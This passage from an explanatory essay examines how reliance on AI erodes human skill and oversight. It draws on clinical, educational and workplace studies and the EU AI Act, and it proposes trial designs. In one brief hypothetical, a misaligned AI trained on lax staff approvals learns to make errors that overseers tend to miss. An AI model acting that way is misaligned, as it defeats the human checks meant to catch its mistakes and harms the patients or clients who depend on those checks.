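A study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 gives an idea of how many clinicians could be affected. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues examined the use of a clinical AI platform by 952,008 verified US clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, according to Nonalgorithmic. These clinicians asked it about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, the company that runs the platform.

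Physicians within ten years of graduation used the AI tool most, with a share of use about two and a half times their share of the workforce. Doctors still in training came next. Many of these users are still building the judgement they need to check its answers, so never acquiring that skill (never-skilling) is a greater concern for them than losing it (deskilling). Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions concerned a field other than the clinician's own, where doctors most need help and are least able to recognise a wrong answer. The share was highest in emergency medicine.

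The study measured use, so it doesn't show whether the answers were right, whether doctors checked them, or whether patients did better. Fewer than one in seven of the physicians' questions were about diagnosis. A doctor who looks up a drug dose isn't necessarily handing over much judgement, and might have looked it up in a textbook ten years ago.

### Multiplying the two error rates

Whether oversight fails depends on the AI and the people together. In a simple model:

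undetected errors = AI's error rate × share of its errors that people miss

Suppose a hospital's AI makes an error in 10% of its reports and the staff miss 20% of those errors. Then 2% of reports contain an error that nobody catches. The hospital installs a better version, which makes errors in only 2% of reports, but the staff grow used to it and miss 60% of them. Undetected errors fall to 1.2% of reports, so patients are safer even though the staff are three times as likely to miss an error.

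Now suppose the AI starts making errors in 20% of reports. The staff as they are now would miss errors in 12% of all reports, compared with 4% for the staff as they used to be.

| AI's error rate | Staff miss 20% of errors | Staff miss 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 20% | 4% | 12% |

An evaluator could not tell whether patients were safer by looking only at the AI's error rate, which fell by four-fifths, or only at the staff's miss rate, which tripled. The two risks can have separate causes, but they need to be measured together because the harm from each depends on the size of the other. Each additional AI error does three times as much harm, on average, when staff miss 60% of errors as when they miss 20%.

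The table also shows that while the AI is working well, the hospital is better off than before, but by less than if staff had kept their skill. With the better AI and staff who had stayed in practice, only 0.4% of reports would contain an undetected error.

As with the ambulance services, dependence looks fairly good on long-run averages. If the AI is in its bad state on no more than about 7% of days, the hospital with the better AI and the less watchful staff will still let through fewer errors overall than the 2% it let through under the old arrangement. The danger is that the errors all come at once, and people who have stopped checking may take a long time to notice the change.

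There are real examples of both situations. Sánchez describes a large Swedish trial in which radiologists screened some women for breast cancer with AI support and others in the usual way. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that screening missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). Sánchez also describes a model that hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Routine use had not revealed how poorly the model performed, but in an outside test it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

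The model in the table leaves out the amount of work. If the better AI lets a hospital produce five times as many reports, undetected errors will rise from 20 in 1,000 reports to 60 in 5,000, even though the rate has fallen. Agents make this increase more likely because they can produce far more work than the people who oversee them.

It also assumes that people are equally likely to miss any error, which could be false for a misaligned AI. If its developer had trained it on approvals from staff who had stopped checking, it might make few errors overall but mostly ones that people overlook. With an error rate of 2% and a miss rate of 90%, for example, 1.8% of reports would contain an undetected error. Some of the misses would be due to the staff's lost skill and some to what the AI had learned, and it would be hard to tell how much each contributed. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this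 situation, and it is where treating dependence and misalignment separately would work least well.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The article also names automation bias, and requires that overseers be able to stay aware that they may rely on the system automatically or too much.

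Awareness is a modest standard. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had training in AI and were free to reject the chatbot's advice, but its errors still misled them. Another part of the Act requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 does not set what share of a system's errors an overseer should be able to catch, or require anyone to measure that ability again after five years of use. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticise oversight rules in general for listing what overseers must do, with little on whether they realistically can.

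An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will not bind the providers of those systems until then.

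## Which remedies reduce harmful dependence

If changing an AI's behaviour prevents people from losing skills, that behaviour was probably part of the cause, which supports the misalignment view. If people also need practice, different incentives or new rules to keep their skills, that supports the view that dependence is a separate risk. Researchers can randomise a chatbot's replies far more easily than staff schedules at a hospital, so successful trials will tend to involve changes to the AI, whatever the cause of the harm.

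### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used such features, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", long before AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI advising them picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its advice and explanation appeared immediately. One forcing design made participants commit to an answer before seeing the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third made them click a button to see it.

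| | No AI | Ordinary advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it picked the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI gave wrong advice about a meal, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. On the full decision, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, they followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were not tested later without the AI, so the experiment does not show whether forcing reduces dependence.

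Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that people lost about as much by ignoring good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% with ordinary advice. At those rates, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If the AI were wrong about 5% of meals, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly 4 percentage points. Forcing might still be worthwhile in a job where one missed error can kill someone.

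People rated the forcing designs as somewhat more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. But the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing worsened automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, who stop paying attention when a system interrupts them too often.

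Forcing also has an uncertain effect on how well people check an AI's plans, which overseers of agents often have to do. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. Those who examined assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but not clearly fewer than those who did neither. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate judgements.

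People can also make themselves think first by waiting to use AI. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) describes an experiment in which people analysed documents and wrote an argument. When they had enough time, those who used AI early did worse, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the AI's initial framing. Those who thought the problem through before using it engaged more deeply with opposing views. When time was short, having AI from the start improved the work, so waiting is a disadvantage for anyone with a tight deadline.

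### Assistants that compare, hint or ask

Some designs are meant to teach people as they use the AI. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca and another team had 628 people recommend exercise for fictional characters. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI chose pilates. An ordinary explanation gave the reasons for that choice. A contrastive one said that many people would choose resistance training, and explained that pilates does more for flexibility.

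People who saw contrastive explanations became better at making the decisions alone than people who saw ordinary ones, and were no less accurate while using the AI. This is unusually good evidence that the way an AI presents its advice affects what people learn from it. But the gain was in immediate performance, as Trattner notes, so it may not last. To use this design, a developer would also have to build a model of the mistakes people are likely to make on each task.

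A tutor that asks questions can also help people learn, though it takes longer. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for the sides of a partly fenced field. After each attempt at three practice problems, participants received the correct answer, a standard explanation, an AI explanation of their own mistake, or a chat with an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked guiding questions. The tutor led people to the right answer after 64% of their errors.

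In a test immediately afterwards, people who had used the questioning tutor scored 9 percentage points higher on harder versions of the practice problems than people who had read explanations. They did no better on a problem that needed a different skill or on one that combined several skills. The 9-point difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and sessions with the tutor took 13.3 minutes, against about 7 for the others. Asher and colleagues did not test whether people would have learned as much by spending the extra six minutes on more problems.

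Questioning also worked fairly well in British classrooms under human supervision. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial with 165 pupils, Google's LearnLM model drafted messages that a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time after this help and 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone, though the margins of error overlap. Tutors often had to step in because the AI kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience.

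The largest trial, which covered whole courses, is *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The researchers helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes, which had about 7,200 students in all, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. Scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when averaged by class, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. The true effect could be from almost nothing to about twice this estimate.

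Most of the instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI would give an answer. The instructors also built simulations, role-plays and tools for finding course material, and Li and colleagues could not tell which of these approaches raised the scores. The tools took work to build and maintain. One instructor rewrote the instructions several times, but the AI kept answering the discussion questions.

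These trials mostly show that a well-designed AI can help people learn. They provide less evidence that it can prevent a loss of learning, because most did not include a group that could ask a chatbot for answers. The experiment by Bastani and colleagues included such a group, and their guided tutor prevented most or all of the harm that the open chatbot caused.

### Practice without the AI

People can also keep their skills by working without the machine. Airline pilots, for example, return to the simulator for recurrent training. Bainbridge proposed something similar for plant operators but had no trial to support it, and the pilot studies described earlier measured how automation had affected pilots' skills, not whether required practice preserves them. If Casner and others are right that hand-flying survives better than the ability to diagnose a failure, pilots need to practice diagnosis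 as well as flying by hand. Simulator sessions take pilots and instructors away from scheduled flights, and an airline has to pay for them every year.

The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies give indirect evidence on whether regular work without AI helps, because doctors in both kept switching between working with AI and without it. If the Polish doctors' fall in detection was a real loss of skill or attention, doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI did not prevent it. If the fall came from the heavier workload, the lack of a decline in Japan is mildly reassuring. Neither study measured the effect of days without AI, because neither compared doctors who had them with doctors who had none.

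Lenharo cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying on AI too much. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, reports that the US hospital system Banner Health scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards for physicians' skills and independent judgement. A hospital would have to test its trainees without AI to find out whether these precautions preserve skill.

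A medical trainee who works without AI takes longer and may miss things the AI would have caught. Practising on old cases avoids the risk to patients but still takes extra time.

### Paying people and holding them responsible

Paying people for accuracy may reduce overreliance. Shaw and Nave's participants followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers when they received both money and immediate feedback, but the effect of the money alone is unknown.

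How a bonus affects dependence depends on what the employer rewards. If a firm pays a trainee accountant a bonus for accurate balance sheets and the chatbot is better at them than she is, she will earn most by letting it do the work and checking for mistakes. The bonus would then reduce overreliance but could increase dependence. To reward her for keeping the skill, the firm would have to pay for what she can do without the chatbot. The learning experiments that paid for unassisted answers did not vary the payment, so they don't show whether this would work.

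According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman make a related argument that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because an AI cannot accept risk or own the outcome. Their argument concerns who should decide, and it includes no measurement of the effect on skill. Accountability might make a doctor check more carefully, but it might also make her reject good advice for fear of being blamed for following it, or leave her answering for errors she had no realistic chance of noticing.

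### Why people choose the easier version

As with the trainee accountant's balance sheets, the effort of thinking is immediate, but the benefit comes later and is hard to notice. People also misjudge how much they are learning. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred easy, passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, although they learned more from demanding ones.

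People don't always dislike the harder version, though. They found Asher and colleagues' questioning tutor less frustrating than reading explanations, even though it took nearly twice as long and the researchers had predicted it would seem more of a burden. Li and colleagues found no detectable change in students' satisfaction with their courses. People may not have disliked the questioning tutor because it usually led them to succeed at something they had just failed, whereas a 30-second wait only delays an answer.

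But a researcher or instructor had chosen the help these people were rating. When the Tennessee pupils could choose whether to use Khan Academy's AI tutor, they mostly didn't use it. *One Click Away* reports that 96% of them tried it at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The pupils' gains were about what practice on Khan Academy produces without AI.

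Voluntary adoption may miss the people who most need help. In the meal experiment, forcing clearly improved the full decision only for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and they are presumably also the most likely to turn such a feature on. Khan Academy has since changed its tutor to start automatically during practice. A school or employer can make a similar choice for all its students or staff, but someone who pays for her own chatbot can switch to one that just answers.

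Requiring people to use an AI tutor is not a proven solution either. *One Click Away* also reports an experiment in one class where some pupils had to use an AI tutor after making mistakes. AI help improved accuracy on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard propose "critical AI feedback", which would exercise users' memory and reflection, and "disengagement", which would encourage people to use AI less. They see no apparent economic incentive for companies to adopt either, particularly disengagement, so they also call for information campaigns and regulation. They have not tested any of these proposals.

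### What a successful remedy shows about the cause

The trials give the misalignment view some support. People learned different amounts from the contrastive and ordinary explanations, even though both came with the same recommendations. In Turkey, the guided tutor did less harm than the open chatbot. In both cases the AI's behaviour affected what people could do alone, as it must for the misalignment view to explain anything.

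Other results suggest that people's circumstances affect dependence. The tutor in Tennessee coached pupils as a good teacher might, but most of them hardly used it. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, money and feedback helped even though the chatbot stayed the same. These results are easier to explain if dependence has causes separate from misalignment.

A remedy can work without identifying everything that caused the harm, because harm often needs more than one cause. Suppose a trainee accountant loses her skills only if her chatbot gives her corrected balance sheets *and* her firm gives her no time to work through them. If a developer makes the chatbot give hints instead, she will stop losing her skills, and the developer may conclude that the chatbot was to blame. If her manager gives her an extra day for each sheet, she will also stop losing them, and the manager may blame the old deadline.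 Each would be right about one cause but would not have ruled out the other.

Some remedies also work regardless of the cause. Simulator practice can restore a pilot's skills whether he lost them through years of autopilot or a year of illness. So if practice restores a radiologist's skill, we can infer little about whether her AI was misaligned. A chatbot that gives hints is harder to interpret because it changes the AI's behaviour but probably works by making people practise. Supporters of either view could cite its success as evidence.

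The remedy a person needs helps show what they have lost. Pillay reports that Sam Gilbert, who studies cognition at University College London, distinguishes the incentive to use a mental ability from the capacity to use it. Gilbert accepts that technology distorts incentives but doubts that it changes basic human abilities. By his distinction, a Polish doctor who needed only a reminder to search carefully would have lost a habit, while one who needed months of practice would have lost a skill. An AI that worked exactly as its makers intended could have caused either loss.

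## What evidence would settle the question

The three views differ on whether dependence on AI does harm and whether that harm is distinct from misalignment. These questions need separate studies, because an experiment can show that people lost a skill without showing what caused the loss.

The tool-use view would be hard to defend if long-term AI users' mistakes did more total harm, including on days without the AI, than the mistakes of people who had the same AI but kept their skills in practice. The view that dependence is a separate risk would fail if people lost no important skills, or could regain them within days. It would also fail if the harm disappeared once developers built an AI that protected its users' abilities, with no change in how people worked. The misalignment view would fail if people lost just as much skill with that AI as with one that simply answered their questions.

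### A study of the harm

Suppose researchers randomly assign accountants at a group of firms to work with or without an AI for a year. Everyone takes a test without AI at the start. At the end of the year, the AI users lose access, and everyone takes similar tests that day and two weeks later.

Assigning the AI by lot stops keen or struggling accountants from choosing it and skewing the comparison. The group without AI shows what would have happened anyway, for example if the workload grew as sharply as it did for the Polish colonoscopy doctors. The first test after the AI is removed shows how the firms would cope with a sudden outage. The second shows whether any loss lasts once people have got over the annoyance of losing the AI. But two weeks of working alone is also practice, so a good result on the second test could mean either that the skill survived or that it came back quickly.

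Tests of dependence need a pass mark, because dependence means being unable to do a task *adequately*. A drop in score from 95% to 90% is not dependence if the job requires only 80%. People who won't try the task without AI are also dependent. To find them, researchers could let accountants take a small pay cut to postpone test problems until the AI is back, and count how many do.

An accountant who can still balance a sheet may not look closely when the AI has done it for her. Researchers should therefore plant errors in the AI's work and count how many she catches. During the year, they could put an error in one of every 100 sheets, since a higher rate would put people on their guard, and correct each error before it reaches a client. At the start and end of the year, the accountants who use AI and those who don't would also check the same batch of AI-prepared sheets. The AI users might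 do better because they have learned where the AI tends to go wrong. Researchers would have to count false alarms too, because someone who queries every sheet will catch every error.

The time people take to relearn a skill shows how serious the loss is. Anyone who failed the final test could take a refresher course with a short weekly test. The firm can get through a long outage if most people pass within a week, but not if they need six months. Trainees who never learned the skill will probably take longer than rusty accountants, even if both get the same low score on the first day.

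The tool-use view depends mostly on the total number of errors that get through, counting both the days when people work with the AI and the days when they work alone. In an invented example, accountants who never use AI let through 6 errors in every 100 sheets. Accountants who rely on AI let through 2 when it is working and 10 when it is down. If it is down 2% of the time, their overall rate is 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.16 errors per 100 sheets, well below 6. The firm would be worse off with the AI only if an error during an outage cost more than 49 times as much as an error at any other time.

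A third group might use the AI but also keep in practice, and let through 2 errors per 100 sheets while the AI works and 6 while it is down, or 2.08 overall. The lost skill would then add 0.08 errors per 100 sheets, or one error in every 1,250 sheets.

Neither questionnaires nor scores achieved with AI can replace these measures. Trattner points out that people's reports of thinking less critically with AI describe an experience and do not demonstrate a loss of skill. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people's scores with the AI overestimated their later unaided speed.

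### How close existing trials come

The closest thing to this study is the experiment with 133 patent lawyers. Autor (2025) preregistered it in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*. A computer would randomly assign lawyers to work with or without a specialised AI tool, and those with the tool would also use it in their daily work. Shortly after joining and again three months later, the lawyers would draft parts of a patent for a new invention, then critique and correct two sample drafts. Independent experts who did not know which lawyers had used AI would score the work.

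The Signal, a newsletter, gives figures from the finished paper. With the AI, the lawyers' work was 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90. On a task without AI, lawyers who had used the tool still scored 0.32 higher than those who hadn't. The advantage was 0.45 among senior lawyers, while junior lawyers had more good results and also more poor ones. This is evidence against a general loss of skill over three months. But the registered plan mentions no waiting period before the final test, no measure of relearning and no errors planted in the AI's advice.

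Much larger workplace trials are possible. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave an AI tool to half of 6,000 office workers for six months. People who used it spent about three hours less on email each week, but the study didn't test what they could do without it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a large randomised trial in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The AI helped agents respond faster, and the agents with the lowest ratings gained most, but some top performers became slower. The paper leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research. Testing workers without AI at the end of both trials could have provided some of the missing evidence.

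### A protocol for fact-checking

Trattner has written a detailed protocol for one kind of task, judging whether claims are true:

1. Everyone judges some claims without AI, which gives a baseline.
2. Researchers randomly assign people to one of four activities. Some get an AI that gives its verdict first. Some get an AI that shows evidence and makes them commit to a judgement before it reveals its verdict. Some practise without AI, and some do something unrelated.
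3. Immediately afterwards, the people in the two AI groups judge new claims, with the AI switched on or off at random.
4. A week or two later, everyone judges more new claims without AI.

The protocol produces two main figures. The *epistemic transfer effect* is the delayed score after practising with AI minus the delayed score after one of the other activities. The *tool-removal cost* is the score with the AI on minus the score with it off, immediately after practice. Despite its name, the tool-removal cost measures only how much the AI helps at that moment, so it can be large even if people have lost no skill.

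Trattner gives an invented example in which people later score 70% after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. Those who practised with AI score 20 points lower once it is removed. The transfer effect is zero compared with ordinary practice but +10 points compared with no practice. A researcher who compared AI practice only with ordinary practice might conclude that the AI taught people nothing, and one who compared it only with no practice might recommend AI over ordinary practice.

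A study of 552 US adults judging health claims had two design flaws that limit what it can show. Participants whose AI gave its verdict first were right 88.6% of the time with the AI and 69.2% without it. For those whose AI gave evidence first, the figures were 92.1% and 64.3%. But everyone had the AI for the first four claims and not for the last four, so tiredness may explain some of the gap. About eight days later, 474 participants returned and judged new claims without AI. Those who had used the evidence-first version did no better than the others, and possibly slightly worse. The study had no comparison group without practice, so it cannot show whether anyone learned or lost anything.

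The protocol leaves out several things that matter for dependence. A week or two is far too short to show the effects of years of use, and Trattner recommends longer follow-ups for tools that people use repeatedly at work. Planted errors are optional, and the protocol does not measure how long people take to relearn a skill or how many errors get through over a year that includes outages. Comparing the two AI designs helps show whether the AI's behaviour matters, but no group both uses an AI and regularly practises without it, so the protocol cannot show whether practice would protect people who keep using AI.

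### A trial of the cause

If researchers find harm, they can look for its cause by varying the AI's behaviour and people's working habits separately. In a trial with four groups of trainee accountants, two groups would get an assistant that corrects a balance sheet immediately. The other two would get an equally accurate assistant designed to build their skills. It would track what each trainee can do and give hints for errors the trainee could find alone, but give the full answer when a deadline is close. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* recommends that developers aim for users' long-term competence as well as immediate help.

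For each assistant, one group would also spend two hours a week working on old balance sheets without AI. A fifth group would have no AI, so researchers could measure the loss in the other four. The invented figures below show what each view might predict for unassisted performance after a year, in standard deviations above or below the fifth group.

| | Instant answers, no practice | Instant answers, practice | Built for ability, no practice | Built for ability, practice |
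|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate risk | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Ordinary tool use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the misalignment view is right, changing the assistant is enough to prevent the loss of skill. If dependence is a separate risk, the better assistant helps a little, but people who never work alone still lose most of the skill. The tool-use view is also compatible with losses in every group, as long as total errors stay low and nobody needs the skill, so the test scores alone cannot refute it.

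The results might also be −0.40 in the first group and zero in the other three, which would mean that the loss occurs only when people get instant answers and also lack practice. Changing either condition would then prevent it, so the firms could choose the cheaper remedy.

Hints work partly by making people practise, so researchers should record how long each trainee works unaided and make the sessions of practice without AI last about as long as the work with hints. If an hour of working from hints protects as much skill as an hour of practice without AI, the benefit of hints probably comes from the practice.

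Some trainees will probably abandon the hints and use another chatbot at home. Researchers should keep them in their original group when comparing results, because dropping them would leave only the most patient trainees.

### How many people a trial needs

For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting an effect of 0.20, which would move an average person down to about the 42nd percentile, requires 393 people per group.

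The four-group trial can also show whether practice helps more with one assistant than with the other, which statisticians call an interaction. In the misalignment row of the table, practice adds 0.20 with instant answers and nothing with the better assistant, so the interaction is 0.20. Researchers estimate it by subtracting one difference from another, which adds together the uncertainty in both. The 2 in the formula therefore becomes a 4, and the trial needs about 785 people per group, or 3,140 in total. Detecting only an average effect of 0.20 for the assistant or for practice would take about 197 per group.

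Other features of a real trial change these numbers:

- **Dropouts.** If 80% of people take the final test, researchers have to recruit about 982 per group to end up with 785.
- **A test at the start.** If people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the number needed.
- **Whole teams.** Colleagues share tools and habits, so researchers may have to assign whole offices. With 20 people per office and modest similarity between colleagues (a correlation of 0.05), the number needed almost doubles.
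- **People who ignore the AI.** In Dillon and colleagues' trial, the saving on email was 3 hours a week among people who used the tool but 1.4 hours across everyone who was offered it. If using an AI lowered skill by 0.20 and only that proportion used it, a simple comparison would need about 1,800 people per group.

Small trials can miss moderate effects. With 133 lawyers split two to one, as the patent trial planned, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.52 standard deviations. The trial could easily have missed a moderate loss among the junior lawyers alone.

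The tool-use view needs a different calculation, because failing to find a loss does not show that there is none. To support the view, researchers should decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the true difference is smaller. If they choose 0.20 standard deviations and the AI really makes no difference, they need about 429 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is below that threshold.

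### Outages, bans and staggered introductions

AI outages, which happen without any researcher's involvement, come closest to a test of unassisted performance at work because nobody can prepare for them. At the customer-support firm where agents kept part of their gains during outages, agents who lost the AI after one month handled chats hardly any faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were faster. *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the US, takes the outages as evidence that the AI did not deskill the agents.

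That conclusion is reasonable for this firm, but the outages lasted between a few minutes and a few hours, which is too short to show how people would cope with a week without AI. The researchers could measure how long each chat took during an outage but not whether it solved the customer's problem. Customers may also have brought different problems on those days.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, and lifted the ban about four weeks later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers' activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and three other countries during the four working days before the ban and the four after it began. Less experienced Italian programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced programmers'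 overall output did not clearly change.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban over about four months, with 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal. It found that losing ChatGPT lowered output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. It also found that less experienced programmers had gained the most output from having ChatGPT. The studies measured different things over different periods. Novices may have done better for a few days because they stopped struggling with faulty answers, then done worse as they met problems they couldn't solve.

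The two studies share some biases. Programmers could get around the ban with software that hid their location, and other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, remained legal. Public activity on GitHub is also a rough measure of work, and it measures skill even less accurately.

More fundamentally, a fall in output during a ban does not show that anyone has become dependent. Suppose a programmer finishes 10 tasks a week with ChatGPT and 8 during the ban. If she finished 8 before she ever used it, ChatGPT was useful and she has lost no skill. If she used to finish 9, she may have lost some. Her output falls by the same amount in both cases, so researchers need her record from before she had AI. Italians had also had ChatGPT for only about four months, which is very little time to become dependent, so a similar ban today would be far more informative.

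Staggered introductions, in which people start using AI at different times, can provide that earlier record. The best example is the study of Chinese schools by Strömberg and colleagues. Its weakest point is that students reported their own start dates. Teachers told them to check when they had registered with each AI tool, but nobody verified that they did. Students' marks did not start falling before the reported dates, which suggests that students did not often give dates that were too late. Dates that were too early would only make the effect seem to build up more slowly.

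Strömberg and colleagues also checked whether AI users could have affected other students' marks, for example if teachers set easier exams as results fell. They found losses of about 23% on exams that were identical across the county, and non-users' marks did not clearly vary with the share of AI users in their class. These checks make the result more credible, but students still chose when to start using AI.

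Employers could avoid that problem with little extra effort, because many hospitals and firms already introduce software one department at a time. They could draw lots for the order and test everyone without AI before and after. However, the comparison group disappears once the last department has the software, which limits how long researchers can follow the effect.

### What no experiment can settle

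A trial can measure the harm from losing a skill, but people still have to decide whether the skill is worth keeping. In the invented accounting example, practice prevents one error in every 1,250 sheets. If practice takes two hours of a 40-hour week, it uses 5% of the accountants' time. That is probably not worthwhile for routine bookkeeping but might be for air traffic control. Riva and colleagues suggest deciding by a skill's strategic importance and the harm its loss would cause when the system fails. Someone may also want to keep writing her own letters because she values being able to, whatever the error rate.

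Experiments also cannot determine how broadly to define alignment. Suppose a trial found that trainees kept their skills when an AI assistant gave them hints, but not when it gave them instant answers. Researchers who accepted these results could still disagree about whether the second assistant was misaligned, because they define the word differently.

Experiments also have practical limits. Riva and colleagues predict that teams will do worse in an outage if shared AI tools have replaced practice or written records of how the work is done. Researchers could test this by assigning whole teams to different arrangements, but they can't assign some countries to depend on AI for 30 years and keep others for comparison. The AI will also change during any long trial. If researchers keep the same version throughout, they will be studying an outdated product by the end, but if they allow updates,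 they will be unsure which version caused the result.
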